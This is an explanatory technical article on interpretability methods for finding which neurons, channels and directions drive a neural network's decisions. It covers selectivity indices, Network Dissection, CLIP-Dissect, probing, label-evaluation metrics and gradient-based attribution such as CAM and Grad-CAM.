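# Software tools for finding which internal units and features drive a neural network's decisions

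## What it means for a unit to drive a decision

A neural network reaches a decision by arithmetic on thousands or millions of internal numbers, and several open-source libraries rank those numbers by how much they seem to matter. The developer of a network that sorts chest X-rays may want to know which parts of it push an image towards "pneumonia" and away from "healthy", and whether those parts respond to lung tissue or to a tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. This work belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the field's usual cycle, in which researchers split a network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and check the hypothesis against the network's behaviour, for instance by changing a part and running the network again.

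The libraries do not all measure the same thing. "This unit drives the decision" has at least four meanings, and a unit can satisfy one without satisfying another. A four-unit network can show this, once a few terms are defined.

### From an input to a score

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights fixed during training, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The results are the layer's activations. The next layer takes those activations as its input, and so on until the last layer, which gives one number, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts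 the logits into probabilities.

A language model is also a classifier in this sense. Its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and it gives each a logit. Much of the recent evidence about internal units comes from language models, though the same reasoning applies to image classifiers.

The score is the single number that an analysis explains, usually one class's logit or the difference between two logits. If a unit adds 3 to the logit of every class, the score "cat" rises by 3, but the score "cat minus dog", the probabilities and the network's answer do not change. A difference is therefore often the better choice for explaining why the network chose one class over another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) uses the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one specific wrong answer.

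### Neurons, channels and directions

A unit is any part of the network that gives one number per input, or one number per position in the input. The smallest unit is the neuron. Researchers use that word loosely for any single entry in any layer, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses it only for the values immediately after the nonlinear function in a language model's MLP layers. These are the fully connected layers that alternate with attention layers.

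Image networks mostly use filters. A filter is a small set of weights that slides over the picture and produces an activation at each position. The resulting map of activations is called a channel. To rank channels, an analyst can reduce each map to its average or maximum.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 times the first neuron plus 0.8 times the second. A concept may match a direction without matching any single neuron. The direction may involve as few as two to five neurons or the whole layer. There are too many possible directions to list, so people either name a concept and look for its direction, or train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small additional network that learns a large set of candidate directions from the activations.

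### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info describes one in an image model that activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A tool may correctly rank this neuron highest for "cat", but an analyst who looks only at cat pictures will miss that it also responds to cars.

Most of the field adopted superposition as the explanation. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an idea Elhage and colleagues studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that this works when features are sparse. If only a few are present in any one input, two features that share neurons seldom interfere with each other.

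However, a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because a rotation can also produce one, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Take two features, cat and car, and two neurons with activations (cat + car)/√2 and (cat − car)/√2. Both neurons depend on both features, but the layer has a dimension for each feature and the two feature directions are at right angles, so each feature can be recovered exactly. For example, adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives cat.

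More recently, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed superposition as the cause. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image network behind the early examples, with later improvements to its architecture. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 percent, with no change in model size or training data. For language models, Cammarata proposes that neurons come to detect additional, related things. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job.

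Separating what makes a neuron fire from what it then does resolves part of the disagreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron in a language model adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running total that later layers read. In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on two prompts with little in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

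### Four claims in one sentence

Somebody who writes that a unit drives the decision "zebra" may be claiming any of the following:

- The unit responds to zebras. Its activation is higher on pictures of zebras than on other pictures.
- The unit contributed to the zebra score on a given picture. Some calculation assigns it a share of that score.
- The zebra score changes when an experimenter removes the unit, by setting its activation to zero or to an average and rerunning the network.
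- The unit accounts for the difference between a zebra and, say, a horse. Giving it the value that it takes on the horse picture moves the score towards the horse's score.

People too often assume that a unit drives a decision because it responds to the input. A layer can carry information that later layers do not use. Researchers often test for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier probing work that being able to read information out of a model does not establish that the model uses it. Similarly, Shi and colleagues point out that a feature that is easy to describe may have no effect on the output.

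The criterion used to rank units can also determine whether the ranking finds any that affect performance. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes an experiment that switched off 28 neurons of a language model, about 0.006 percent of the total. Performance fell by 17.8 percent when the 28 were those whose impact differed most between random inputs and examples from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. Switching off the 28 with the highest average impact, or 28 chosen at random, made a negligible difference.

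### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network whose last step has four units, a, b, c and d, and this formula for the score of one class:

score = 4 · max(a, b) + d

Unit c has no connection to the output. On an image of the class, a = 1, b = 0.9, c = 1 and d = 1, so the score is 4 · 1 + 1 = 5. On an image of something else, a, b and c are all 0 and d is still 1, so the score is 1.

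Units a, b and c are perfectly selective, since each is active on the class and silent on the other image. Unit d has the same value on both. Based on these activations, a, b and c are equally good candidates for driving the decision, and d is not a candidate.

A common way to calculate a unit's contribution is to multiply its activation by its gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly. Because a is larger than b, a small change in a changes the score at a rate of 4, while a small change in b has no effect. The contributions are therefore 4 · 1 = 4 for a, 0 · 0.9 = 0 for b, 0 for c and 1 for d. They add up to 5, the entire score, so they appear to explain it completely.

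Ranking the units by how much the score drops when each is removed gives a different order. Setting a to zero makes b the maximum, so the score becomes 4 · 0.9 + 1 = 4.6, a drop of only 0.4. Removing b or c alone doesn't change the score. Removing d lowers it by 1, so d ranks first even though its value is the same for both images. Removing a and b together lowers the score by 4.

To explain the difference between the images, one can replace a unit's value with its value on the other image. Unit d is 1 on both images, so replacing it leaves the score at 5. Replacing a alone again lowers the score by 0.4, replacing b or c alone doesn't change it, and replacing a and b together lowers it by 4, the whole gap between 5 and 1. Values can also be copied from the image of the class into the other image. Copying a alone then raises the score from 1 to 5, and copying b alone raises it to 4.6.

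| | a | b | c | d | a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on the class | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | |
| Activation on the other image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Drop in score when removed | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Drop when given the other image's value | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Rise when copied into the other image | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each of the four claims ranks the units differently. By response, a, b and c tie ahead of d. By contribution, a comes first, then d, with b and c at zero. By removal, d comes before a. By difference, only a has an effect, provided that units are swapped out of the image of the class one at a time.

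Some of these disagreements arise because gradient times input is only a first-order estimate of what would happen if the input went to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it this way and warns that it misleads where the local gradient is zero, as it is for unit b. For unit a, the estimate of 4 is ten times the true drop because it extends the slope at a = 1 down to a = 0, but the slope is zero once a falls below 0.9.

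Unit d has a counterpart in a real model. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities with two options each. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27 percent, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, the selected neurons mattered. But when Yavuz instead gave them the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were nearly constant: the median deviation from their average on other questions was 0.12, compared with a median size of 2.53. The answer depended on this steady signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about the particular city.

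### When units stand in for each other

Units a and b are redundant because either can mostly substitute for the other. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one had thrown, so a test that cancels one throw at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends also injecting high activations where a unit is normally inactive, which revealed b's effect in the last row of the table. Mueller notes, however, that nobody had yet demonstrated such strict redundancy in large language models, where several causes usually each contribute a measurable amount.

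*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) deals with the problem by defining causal importance for parts jointly. Parts count as unimportant only if removing any or all of them, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. Units b and c can both count as unimportant as long as a stays, but a and b cannot both be unimportant.

Yavuz found something similar with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Copying in the activations of twelve neurons from a simpler question, which asked only for the main character, often made the model prefer "Simba". This worked in 28 cases across three small models, and in 17 of those, at least two groups with no neuron in common could each flip the preference. Finding one such group therefore shows one way to change the answer, but there may be others.

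Single-unit effects can also overstate a group's effect. An experiment in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed groups of 100 neurons from a language model with 250,880 neurons and measured how well the model still predicted the text of its own reasoning. A group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum of its neurons' individual effects, and in 90 percent of the groups it had the opposite sign. The individual effects were mostly too small to distinguish from rounding error. Such small effects are less surprising given how many neurons take part in a prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) estimates that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

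### The steps that the tools share

Whichever claim a library addresses, its user goes through much the same five steps.

1. Load a trained model. The weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Record activations on a chosen set of inputs. Libraries do this with hooks, pieces of code attached to a point in the network. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of TransformerLens, an open-source library whose hooks can store, change or remove activations while a language model runs.
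3. Choose the score, and with it the alternative: zebra against everything, or zebra against horse.
4. Rank the units. In the capital-city experiment Yavuz first estimated each neuron's effect by gradient times activation, then measured the actual effect of zeroing every neuron in two layers. The final twelve were the six strongest by measurement and the next six by estimate, so that neurons weak on their own still had a chance.
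5. Test the ranking by changing the top units and rerunning the model, preferably on inputs that played no part in the selection. Random units from the same layers should get the same treatment. Yavuz advises adding values from other inputs as a second control, since a group can beat random neurons without carrying anything specific to the question.

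## Which units respond to a class or concept

The simplest evidence comes from running a network on many inputs and recording the activations, without changing anything inside it. An analyst can use these recordings to find the units most active on zebras, or the concept that best describes when a given unit is active. The analyst cannot tell from the recordings whether later layers use a unit, as unit c in the toy network illustrates.

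### A number for class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over all the test images of each class. Then they take the highest class average, μ_max, and the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

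The class selectivity index compares a unit's average activation on its highest class with its average across the other classes, dividing the difference by the sum. For a channel, each activation is the average of the activation map over its positions. Suppose a channel averages 6 on zebras and 2, 1 and 0 on horses, dogs and cars. The other classes average 1, so the selectivity is (6 − 1)/(6 + 1) = 0.71. A unit with the same average for every class gets 0, and a unit active on only one class gets 1. To find candidates for "zebra", an analyst can keep the units whose highest class is zebra and sort them by this index.

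The division removes information about the size of the activations, so a channel that averages 0.006 on zebras and 0.001 elsewhere also gets 0.71. The index can also be low for an informative unit. With ten classes, a unit that is equally active on five kinds of striped animal and silent on everything else separates the two groups perfectly, but its selectivity is only (1 − 4/9)/(1 + 4/9) = 0.38. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, lowered the selectivity of their channels but raised the mutual information.

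The score stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative, as after a ReLU. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore measures activations after the nonlinear function, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit is never active. Many newer networks use the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU that can output small negative values. A unit averaging 0.2 on zebras and −0.1 elsewhere would then score 3. For the GELU layers of a vision transformer, *Feature contamination* (2024) uses absolute values in the denominator. This keeps the score from exceeding 1, but gives practically 1 to every unit whose two averages have opposite signs, however close to zero they are.

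### Matching channels to labelled parts of images

Class labels can identify a channel that responds to zebras, but not one that responds to stripes or legs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares channels with labelled regions inside each picture. It uses a dataset called Broden, which merges several existing image collections and has labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

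1. Run the network on the Broden images and record the channel's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in values by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either marked or labelled. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. The counts run over all the relevant images before the division.
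6. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two regions overlap on 400, the IoU is 400/(1,000 + 3,000 − 400) = 0.11, so the channel counts as a dog detector.

The cutoff is as low as 0.04 because the threshold in step 2 keeps scores low. A channel marks only about 0.5 percent of pixels. Even if all of them fall on a concept that covers 5 percent of pixels, the IoU is only about 0.1, and a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can hardly reach 0.04. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

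Raters also judged the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image network, that was trained to recognize scenes. Among the channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37 percent in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91 and 82 percent. Part of the gap comes from the dataset, because Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the early channels well. Any channel that responds to something missing from Broden gets a poor score, however consistently it responds.

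In another experiment, the researchers mixed the 256 channels of one layer with a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, so the rotated layer supports the same decisions, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. The count of detectors therefore describes how a layer distributes information among its channels, not how well the network classifies.

### Replacing hand labels with an image-text model

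Outlining objects by hand is slow, and it fixes the list of concepts in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the outlines with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the picture. An analyst can therefore use any set of images with any list of words. *CLIP-Dissect* mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

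CLIP first scores every image against every word. The network under study then runs on the same images, and the tool records each channel's average activation. For each channel, the tool selects the word whose CLIP scores best match the channel's activations.

The choice of matching rule has a large effect. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the final layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, where each neuron is known to represent one class. With the class names as candidates and ImageNet validation images as the probing dataset, cosine similarity between the two columns of numbers named 15.9 percent of neurons correctly, while a rule called SoftWPMI named 95 percent correctly. SoftWPMI uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. It adds up the log-probabilities that the concept appears in them, weighting the most strongly activating images slightly more, and subtracts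 a penalty for concepts that also fit other neurons' top images.

The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. However, averaging over the activation map discards where in the picture the channel was active, which makes low-level concepts harder to identify. The method also depends on what CLIP has learned, and may not work on specialized material such as astronomical images.

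The same experiment shows how much a label depends on the probing dataset. With the same network and candidate names, accuracy on the final-layer neurons fell from 95 percent with ImageNet images to 70.5 percent with Broden images and 46.2 percent with CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday pictures. A label can be right even when no picture shows the concept, so anybody checking labels against the pictures would reject some correct ones. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but CLIP-Dissect used it to name the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and to identify two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

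Oikarinen and Weng also compared the labels of neurons in the second-to-last layer with the names of the classes they feed, which gives some indication of how closely a label relates to use. Similarity between label and class name correlated with the connecting weight at 0.12 over all two million weights, and at 0.26 among the 50,000 largest. So a neuron labelled with something like zebras tends to have a larger weight to "zebra", but the relationship is far too weak to infer the weight from the label or the label from the weight.

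### Ranking neurons in language models

*NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes NeuroX, an open-source Python toolkit that ranks a language model's neurons by their relevance to a property of words, such as being a noun. The user supplies a model and a text with a label for each word. NeuroX can also label unlabelled text using a word list, a pattern or a short function, such as one that marks every word ending in "-ing". It then records the neurons' activations. For a word that spans several tokens, it uses the first activation, the last or the average.

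The main ranking method is a linear probe. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts a label such as "noun" if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the labels. Neurons with large positive or negative weights change the total most for a given change in activation, so they come first in the ranking.

The analyst needs to put all neurons on the same scale before ranking them by weight, because a neuron whose activations are ten times smaller than another's needs ten times the weight to have the same effect. Redundant neurons also complicate the ranking. An L1 penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero and may keep only one of two near-identical neurons, while an L2 penalty tends to split the weight between them. NeuroX offers probes with either penalty or a mixture of the two. To reduce the duplication,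 Dalvi and colleagues provide a function that groups similar neurons before probing.

The toolkit can check a ranking by training a new classifier on the top neurons alone and comparing its accuracy with that of one trained on all the neurons. It can also list the words that activate a neuron most. One neuron in the language model RoBERTa responded most to "supplied", "deposited", "supervised", "paled" and "summoned", all past-tense verbs. The top words for a neuron associated with verbs ending in "-ing" were "exciting", "turning", "seeing", "owning" and "bonuses", the last of which does not fit the pattern.

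A probe may succeed because it learned the task on its own. Activations usually carry a lot of information about which word the model is reading. With enough neurons and training examples, a probe can memorize that "table" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, even if the model never groups nouns together. The probe's large weights would then be on neurons that help distinguish individual words.

NeuroX includes the control task, a safeguard that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The analyst gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "table" might always be 1 and "chair" always 2, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe can score high only by memorizing them. If a probe reaches 97 percent on nouns and verbs but also 92 percent on the arbitrary labels, its 97 percent is weak evidence that the network encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between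 the two accuracies selectivity, which is unrelated to the class selectivity index.

The earlier caution about probes still applies after a good result on the control task. Dalvi and colleagues warn that most neuron-ranking methods rely on correlations between neurons and the input, and may not reflect the knowledge a model uses to make its predictions.

### How to tell whether a label fits

Researchers have graded neuron labels in many incompatible ways. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework, NeuronEval. Each method uses a metric to compute a score from two lists. One list holds the unit's activations across a set of inputs, and the other records whether the proposed concept is present in each. The methods differ in their metric, the source of their concept labels, their probing dataset, and whether a list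 entry stands for a whole input or for a single pixel or token.

Their introductory example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three and silent on the rest. Four possible labels get these scores:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
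| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall here is the share of the neuron's active inputs that show the concept. Two of the three active pictures show a dog, so "dog" has a recall of 2/3. Precision is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the neuron. Both dogs activate it, so its precision is 1. This convention treats the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Using the neuron as a dog detector would instead treat the dogs as the truth, which swaps the two names. Published work uses both conventions, so it helps to check the formula.

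For a neuron that responds to pets, recall gives the label "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat" as well. Only IoU scores "pet" above the other labels. The flaw in recall matters because the most common human evaluation measures only recall. In that evaluation, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label describes them.

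Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two tests. The missing-labels test starts from the correct concept labels and removes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels has about doubled, which makes the concept too broad. A usable metric should give a lower score after either change. To pass, its score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units. The researchers applied the tests to real units from vision and language models and to simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

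The table gives the percentage of real units for which each metric's score fell. "Active" means the activation is among the unit's highest. "Top-and-random" means half of the sampled inputs come from those with the strongest activations.

| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson correlation of the two lists | 99.4 | 99.9 | Pass |
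| Cosine similarity | Angle between the two lists | 99.5 | 99.3 | Pass |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | 95.6 | 99.5 | Pass |
| IoU | Inputs with both activity and concept, divided by inputs with either | 93.6 | 99.8 | Pass |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7 | 99.8 | Pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with the concept as the truth | 99.2 | 95.6 | Borderline |
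| WPMI | Fit to active inputs, minus a penalty for common concepts | 95.9 | 58.8 | Borderline |
| Recall | Share of active inputs with the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | Accuracy averaged over active and inactive inputs | 98.7 | 53.7 | Fail |
| AUC | Chance that an active input has a higher concept value than an inactive one | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on the skewed sample | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fail |
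| Precision | Share of inputs with the concept that are active | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fail |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Accuracy averaged over inputs with and without the concept | 64.2 | 99.5 | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that an input with the concept has a higher activation than one without | 52.8 | 100.0 | Fail |
| MAD | Mean activation with the concept minus mean without | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fail |
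| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which activity and concept agree | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fail |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64.1 | 49.2 | Fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random | Correlation of ranks on the skewed sample | 80.0 | 59.8 | Fail |

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 100,000 images, and its label matches those 100 exactly. Wrongly adding the label to 100 other images lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999 and AUC to 0.9995, but it lowers IoU to 0.5 and correlation to 0.71. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, whose features are active on few inputs by design.

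The failure of top-and-random sampling affects earlier work on language models, which used it because having a model judge every token takes a lot of compute. Oversampling the strongest activations makes correlation behave more like recall, which explains why a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for neuron descriptions that had scored very well on correlation.

A second experiment used units whose meaning is known, such as final-layer neurons. It measured how consistently each metric ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with a perfect score being 1. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, then cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84, while recall scored only 0.67. Cosine similarity did well, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones, and that passing the two tests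 is only a minimum requirement.

NeuronEval grades descriptions of what activates a unit. Its creators consider the unit's effect on the output equally important, but descriptions of that effect may need different grading methods.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Many labelling tools have the same weakness as the human evaluations because they also start from the inputs with the highest activations. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons but may get the label "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons. Several tools labelled another neuron "spider", although it responds to spider webs and the image with its fifth-highest activation showed a web with no spider.

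The choice of dataset can make a neuron's top examples more misleading. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons in the language model BERT whose top examples suggested a clear meaning in one dataset and a completely different one in another. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets and partly to looking only at top examples.

Bouanani and colleagues' remedy, CSP, adds counterexamples. For each of a neuron's 30 strongest images, it uses CLIP to find the most similar image among those that activate the neuron less than average. For the carton neuron, this might be a cat on a sofa. CSP then subtracts some or all of the first image's CLIP representation that lies along the second's. If p and n are the two representations, scaled to length 1, the result is p − γ(p · n)n, where γ sets the strength of the removal from 0 to 1. This shrinks the component for "cat" while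 keeping the one for "carton". CSP averages the results, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the word closest to the average.

To test the labels, the researchers had an image generator draw each one and measured how strongly the pictures activated the neuron. CSP's labels produced activations about 6 percent higher than CLIP-Dissect's. But this measure favours narrow labels, because it doesn't penalize a label for leaving out other things that activate the neuron. CSP scored 0.24 and an older method, Linear Explanations, scored 0.28 on correlation over real images.

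The subtraction can also go too far. The counterexamples for an elephant neuron were other animals from the same habitat, so CSP removed much of the animal concept and labeled the neuron "elephant tree", a plant. Halving γ gave "African elephant". On images of skin lesions, the two sets of pictures were so similar that full-strength CSP did worse than CLIP-Dissect. But the half-strength version did best once the candidate labels included ones that a language model had written from both sets.

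A study with human raters suggests that covering the whole range of activations matters more than sophisticated wording. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested five tools on 100 random neurons in each of two image networks. Raters marked which images contained the concept in a tool's label, and the researchers estimated how well the concept's presence correlated with the neuron's activations across all images. Having three raters check every image would have cost about $600 for each of the 1,000 labels. The researchers kept the total to $720 by sampling the images most likely to affect the result, correcting for the uneven sampling, and combining the raters' answers with a model's estimates.

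The average correlations were low:

| Tool | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 |

Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations was designed to predict the full range of activations. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat", but here it was limited to a single concept like the others. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, sometimes produced very accurate descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues think these two methods did worse overall because they concentrate on the examples that activate a neuron most and their descriptions vary more in quality. The raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time in a pilot, and such mistakes may have lowered all the figures.

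*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose and revise labels for a neuron. The model receives a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator draws five pictures of the new concept, the network under study processes them, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the model also proposes a summary of the best concepts. For one neuron, an early candidate was "pool table" and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the winning labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

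LINE reached an average inverse AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, which means that an image generated from LINE's label for a neuron nearly always activated that neuron more than an ordinary image did. But the correlation between the neuron's activation and how well the label fitted each real image was only 0.047. This was still the best result of the four tools tested, and the correlation is noisy because a model estimated the fit. Zaigrajew and colleagues included correlation because the usual AUC and MAD scores fail the NeuronEval tests, and because an evaluation that uses LINE's own image generator might favor it. These results suggest that LINE is good at finding something that strongly activates a neuron, but that its label predicts little of how the activation varies across ordinary images. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the search may pursue only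 one, although the list of scored concepts can help an analyst spot the others.

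## How much each unit contributed to a score

An attribution divides a score among the units that led to it. It therefore depends on the layers above a unit as well as the unit's own activations, unlike a label or selectivity index, which depends only on those activations. Each unit gets one number per image, positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. To rank units for a class, analysts usually average these numbers over many images.

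### Reading contributions from the last layer

In some image networks the division is exact. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over its positions, multiply each average by a weight for the class, and add up the products. If F_k is channel k's average and w_k is its weight for "zebra", then

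zebra score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

and channel k contributed w_k · F_k. With weights of 2, 0.5 and −1 and averages of 3, 4 and 1, three channels contribute 6, 2 and −1 to a score of 7. The same sum can run position by position, adding up each channel's weight times its activation there. This gives a class activation map, or CAM, which shows where in the picture the score came from.

Zhou and colleagues ranked units for a whole class by weight alone. The top units for "lakeland terrier" included detectors of dog faces and body fur, and those for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces. But a unit with a weight of 5 and a typical average activation of 0.1 contributes less than one with a weight of 1 and an average activation of 2. Averaging w_k · F_k over images of the class accounts for both weight and activation.

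Few networks came with this structure in 2015. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from theirs and retrain them, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percent in classification performance. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by replacing the weight with a gradient. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all positions of the activation map:

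α_k = average over positions of ∂score/∂A_k

Here A_k is the channel's activation at a position. In a network of the CAM type, α_k equals w_k divided by the number of positions, so both methods rank the channels identically. In other networks, α_k is a local estimate. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its α_k, adds up the maps and sets negative totals to zero. On the image network VGG-16, Grad-CAM's heat maps located objects about as well as CAM's (56.5 against 57.2 percent error). The network's classification error stayed at 30.4 percent with Grad-CAM but rose to 33.4 percent with CAM.

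Grad-CAM's last step is only for display. *GRALIS* (2026) points out that this step removes positions where the weighted total is negative, not individual channels, and is not mathematically required. Someone ranking channels should skip it, since a channel that counts against the class is also informative. *GRALIS* also notes that Grad-CAM's numbers need not add up to the score. One reason is that Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient across positions. Suppose a channel has activations of 2 and 0 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1. Multiplying position by position gives a contribution of 2, but the average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight.

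### From a single gradient to an average of many

Gradient times activation comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at one point. Let h_j be the activation of unit j on the image, h′_j its activation on a baseline, and F the score. Then

F(h) − F(h′) ≈ Σ_j (h_j − h′_j) · ∂F/∂h_j

With a baseline of zero, each unit's term is its gradient times its activation. One forward and one backward pass compute this product for every unit in every layer. If the baseline is the unit's activation on another input, the gradient is multiplied by the difference between the two activations. Attribution patching uses this product to quickly estimate the effect of swapping activations.

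The approximation is exact when the score is a linear function of the units. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) checks this on a linear classifier, where three attribution methods all give the weight times the difference from the baseline. Their results can differ when there is a ReLU between the units and the score. The choice of method therefore matters little for the last layer before the logits, and more for earlier layers.

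*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to illustrate how gradient times input can miss a contribution. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then saturates, meaning it stays flat as x increases. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns x a contribution of zero, although changing x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

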